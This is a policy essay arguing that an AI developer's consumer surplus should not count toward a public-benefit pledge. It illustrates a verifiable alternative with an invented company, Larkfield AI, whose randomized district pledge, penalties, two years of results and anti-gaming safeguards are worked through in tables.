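Most of the good that AI companies do may come from people using their products. In the foreword to its public benefit report, Anthropic describes a lawyer in India who began reading *Hamlet* with Claude's help and a worker in Colombia who had time to cook with their mother. *Anthropic's Job Is to Build Better AI* (Bolt, 2026), a column for the conservative site Townhall, goes further and contrasts that job with advancing the "public good". If better products are the main public benefit, a developer might reasonably count all its users.

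Economists measure this kind of benefit as consumer surplus, the most a customer would pay for something minus its price. If a designer would pay up to $60 a month for a chatbot that costs $20, her surplus is $40. For free products, researchers can ask people how much money they would want to give the product up. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated in 2025 that American users would want $98 on average to go without generative AI for a month, or about $97 billion a year in total. Almost none of that appears in company accounts or national income.

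A company that keeps its prices low creates more consumer surplus, and that benefit is real. But every successful product creates some surplus. If it counted toward a public-benefit pledge, a developer could keep the pledge by doing what it would have done without one, and would break it only if its business collapsed.

Much of the surplus would exist without the company. Suppose the designer's second choice is a rival chatbot that she values at $55 and that also costs $20. If her first choice disappeared, she would switch, and her surplus would fall from $40 to $35, so the first company adds $5. For ten million customers like her, total surplus is $400 million a month, but the company adds only $50 million of it.

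Nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, so an estimate of the company's effect can be too high or too low. The rival may charge $20 only because it has to compete, in which case the first company also deserves some credit for savings by the rival's customers. A company can measure the effect of a new programme by withholding it from some districts, but it can't do this with a product that is already available everywhere and whose competitors change their prices in response.

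Even a perfect estimate would have three faults as a measure of public benefit.

- It gives more weight to the rich. A banker who would pay $200 to save an hour adds more surplus than a pupil who needs the same tool to pass an exam and could pay $2.
- It assumes that people want what is good for them. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, points out that AI systems can create or intensify the wants they then satisfy, so heavy use is weak evidence of benefit.
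- It leaves out people who lose. One American in Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* had been laid off because the employer wanted to use an AI system instead. That employer's gain would count in a calculation of surplus and the worker's loss would not.

Selling a product can still be part of a public benefit, as it was when drug companies supplied pneumococcal vaccine at a capped price. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh give the older example of Volvo, which introduced the modern three-point seat belt in 1959 and let other manufacturers use the patent for free. Selling better cars to its own customers was ordinary business, but Volvo gave up royalties by opening the patent, which extended the benefit to people who bought other cars.

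A workable rule is that a developer may publish its consumer surplus but may count towards a pledge only what it supplies beyond its commercial plans. Anthropic already makes a similar distinction by keeping its nonprofit discounts outside its Public Benefit Fund. Since a company can always claim that it had no commercial reason to offer a free service, it should have to prove this. It can do so with a comparison group, or by serving a language or region that had no comparable free product.

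### A model pledge

Larkfield AI and all its figures are invented. The company promises free AI in local languages, by app, text message and voice call, in 200 districts across four low-income countries. The verifier draws these districts at random from a list of 400 and uses the other 200 for comparison. About 40 million adults live in the programme districts.

| Term | What Larkfield signs |
|---|---|
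| Metric | Additional users: the rise since 2026 in the share of adults using capable AI in the programme districts, minus the rise in the comparison districts, multiplied by 40 million |
| What counts as use | Using any company's product on the verifier's published list of capable models, on at least four days in the past month |
| Baseline | 6% of adults in both sets of districts, from a survey in November 2026 |
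| Targets | 2 million additional users in November 2027, 3.2 million in 2028 and 4 million in 2029 |
| Data access | The verifier runs its own household survey and can inspect Larkfield's usage logs, prices and service limits by district; it publishes anonymised results |
| Verifier | A university survey team that the four national statistical offices choose, paid from money Larkfield deposits in advance |
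| Penalty | $100 for each user below the target, payable to a named education charity that Larkfield does not control and that can sue for the money |
| Security | Each January, Larkfield deposits that year's largest possible penalty with a bank |
| Missing data | If Larkfield withholds data and the verifier can't report by 31 March, the year's result counts as zero |
| Amendment | Larkfield cannot change the current year's target. Later changes need 12 months' notice, published reasons and the agreement of a panel that the statistical offices appoint |

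Larkfield expects to spend about $40 a year to reach and serve each additional user, so deliberately missing the target would cost more than trying to meet it. Adults in the comparison districts can still use Larkfield's ordinary product. The formula subtracts their use, so Larkfield gets no credit for demand its normal business would have met.

### Two years of results

| | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
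| Share using capable AI, programme districts | 14% | 20% |
| Rise since baseline | 8 points | 14 points |
| Share using capable AI, comparison districts | 8% | 15% |
| Rise since baseline | 2 points | 9 points |
| Difference | 6 points | 5 points |
| Additional users | 2.4 million | 2 million |
| Target | 2 million | 3.2 million |
| Result | Pass | Failure, 1.2 million short |
| Penalty | None | $120 million |

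In 2028 a rival launches a good free chatbot in all four countries, so AI use jumps in the comparison districts as well. Larkfield could truthfully announce that use in its programme districts had more than tripled since 2026, but it still fails because much of the increase would have happened without the programme. The result is reasonable because people in those districts now have another free source of AI, and Larkfield's money could do more good elsewhere. The company can ask the panel to move the programme to a region the rival does not serve, but only from a later year.

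The survey has a margin of error of about one percentage point either way. Larkfield beat its target by one point in 2027, so it might have only just met it. The pledge uses the central estimate every year to avoid arguments over close results. The miss in 2028 was three points, too large to attribute to sampling error.

Suppose Larkfield expects in mid-2028 to fail and quietly cuts the free limits on its ordinary product in the 200 comparison districts. Use there reaches only 12% instead of 15%, which widens the difference between the two groups to eight points, or exactly 3.2 million additional users. Larkfield then passes, although the cut helped nobody and made AI less useful to people in those districts.

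To prevent this, the contract must also require Larkfield to offer its ordinary product on identical conditions in both sets of districts. The verifier can check this with test phones as well as logs. If the penalty for a breach is the year's maximum of $320 million, rather than the $120 million for an honest failure, cheating pays only if Larkfield thinks the chance of detection is below 37.5%. Larkfield could also cheat more subtly by stopping its advertising in the comparison districts, so the verifier should see marketing budgets too.

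### Objections to pledges of this kind

Targets can distort effort, as Hamblin and Shuker argued about health services. Larkfield's staff would probably look first for young men in towns, who are easiest to sign up. More fundamentally, Züger and colleagues don't think an audit can certify that a project has achieved the public interest, which they regard as something a community works out through fair procedures. Ruan rejects any single index of value and holds that a gain in one area cannot make up for falling below a critical threshold in another.

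These are good arguments against calling Larkfield's figure its "public benefit score", but weaker ones against using it to test one promise. Larkfield could reduce the distortion by adding separate minimums for women and for rural adults. Stinckwich and colleagues recommend a small set of mandatory indicators for AI systems that seek recognition as public goods, with funding and renewal tied to regular reporting on outcomes. A small set is sensible because each extra target costs money to check and gives the company another number to manage.

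Anthropic and OpenAI have both argued that fixed promises become outdated in a fast-moving field. The concern is justified for some terms. For example, a promise in 2026 to provide a particular model free until 2030 would leave users with an obsolete model.

Pledges can avoid much of this ageing by setting relative targets instead of fixed quantities. "At least 90% as good as our best paid model" and "no more than half the lowest commercial price" stay meaningful when models improve and prices collapse. A comparison group also adjusts for rivals' progress. If a goal becomes obsolete, Larkfield can propose a new one with a year's notice, but it can't use this to drop a target it is about to miss.

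The last objection is that a company with binding promises will lose to one without them. OpenAI cited the growing number of competitors as a reason for dropping its profit cap, and a forum commenter raised the same problem about the Windfall Clause. Anthropic's record flotation shows that investors will tolerate a public-benefit pledge, but its pledges are too loose to show that investors would tolerate a strict one.

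If Larkfield earns $10 billion a year in revenue, its largest possible penalty in 2028 is about 3% of that. This could hurt in a price war, but investors know the limit in advance and keep all returns beyond it. OpenAI's cap, by contrast, would have taken the most from investors in the company's best years. Larkfield could also promise higher targets that take effect only when two named rivals sign the same contract, which borrows the condition Bova and colleagues assumed for the Windfall Clause. It should keep the basic targets unconditional, or a single rival's refusal would release it from the whole pledge.
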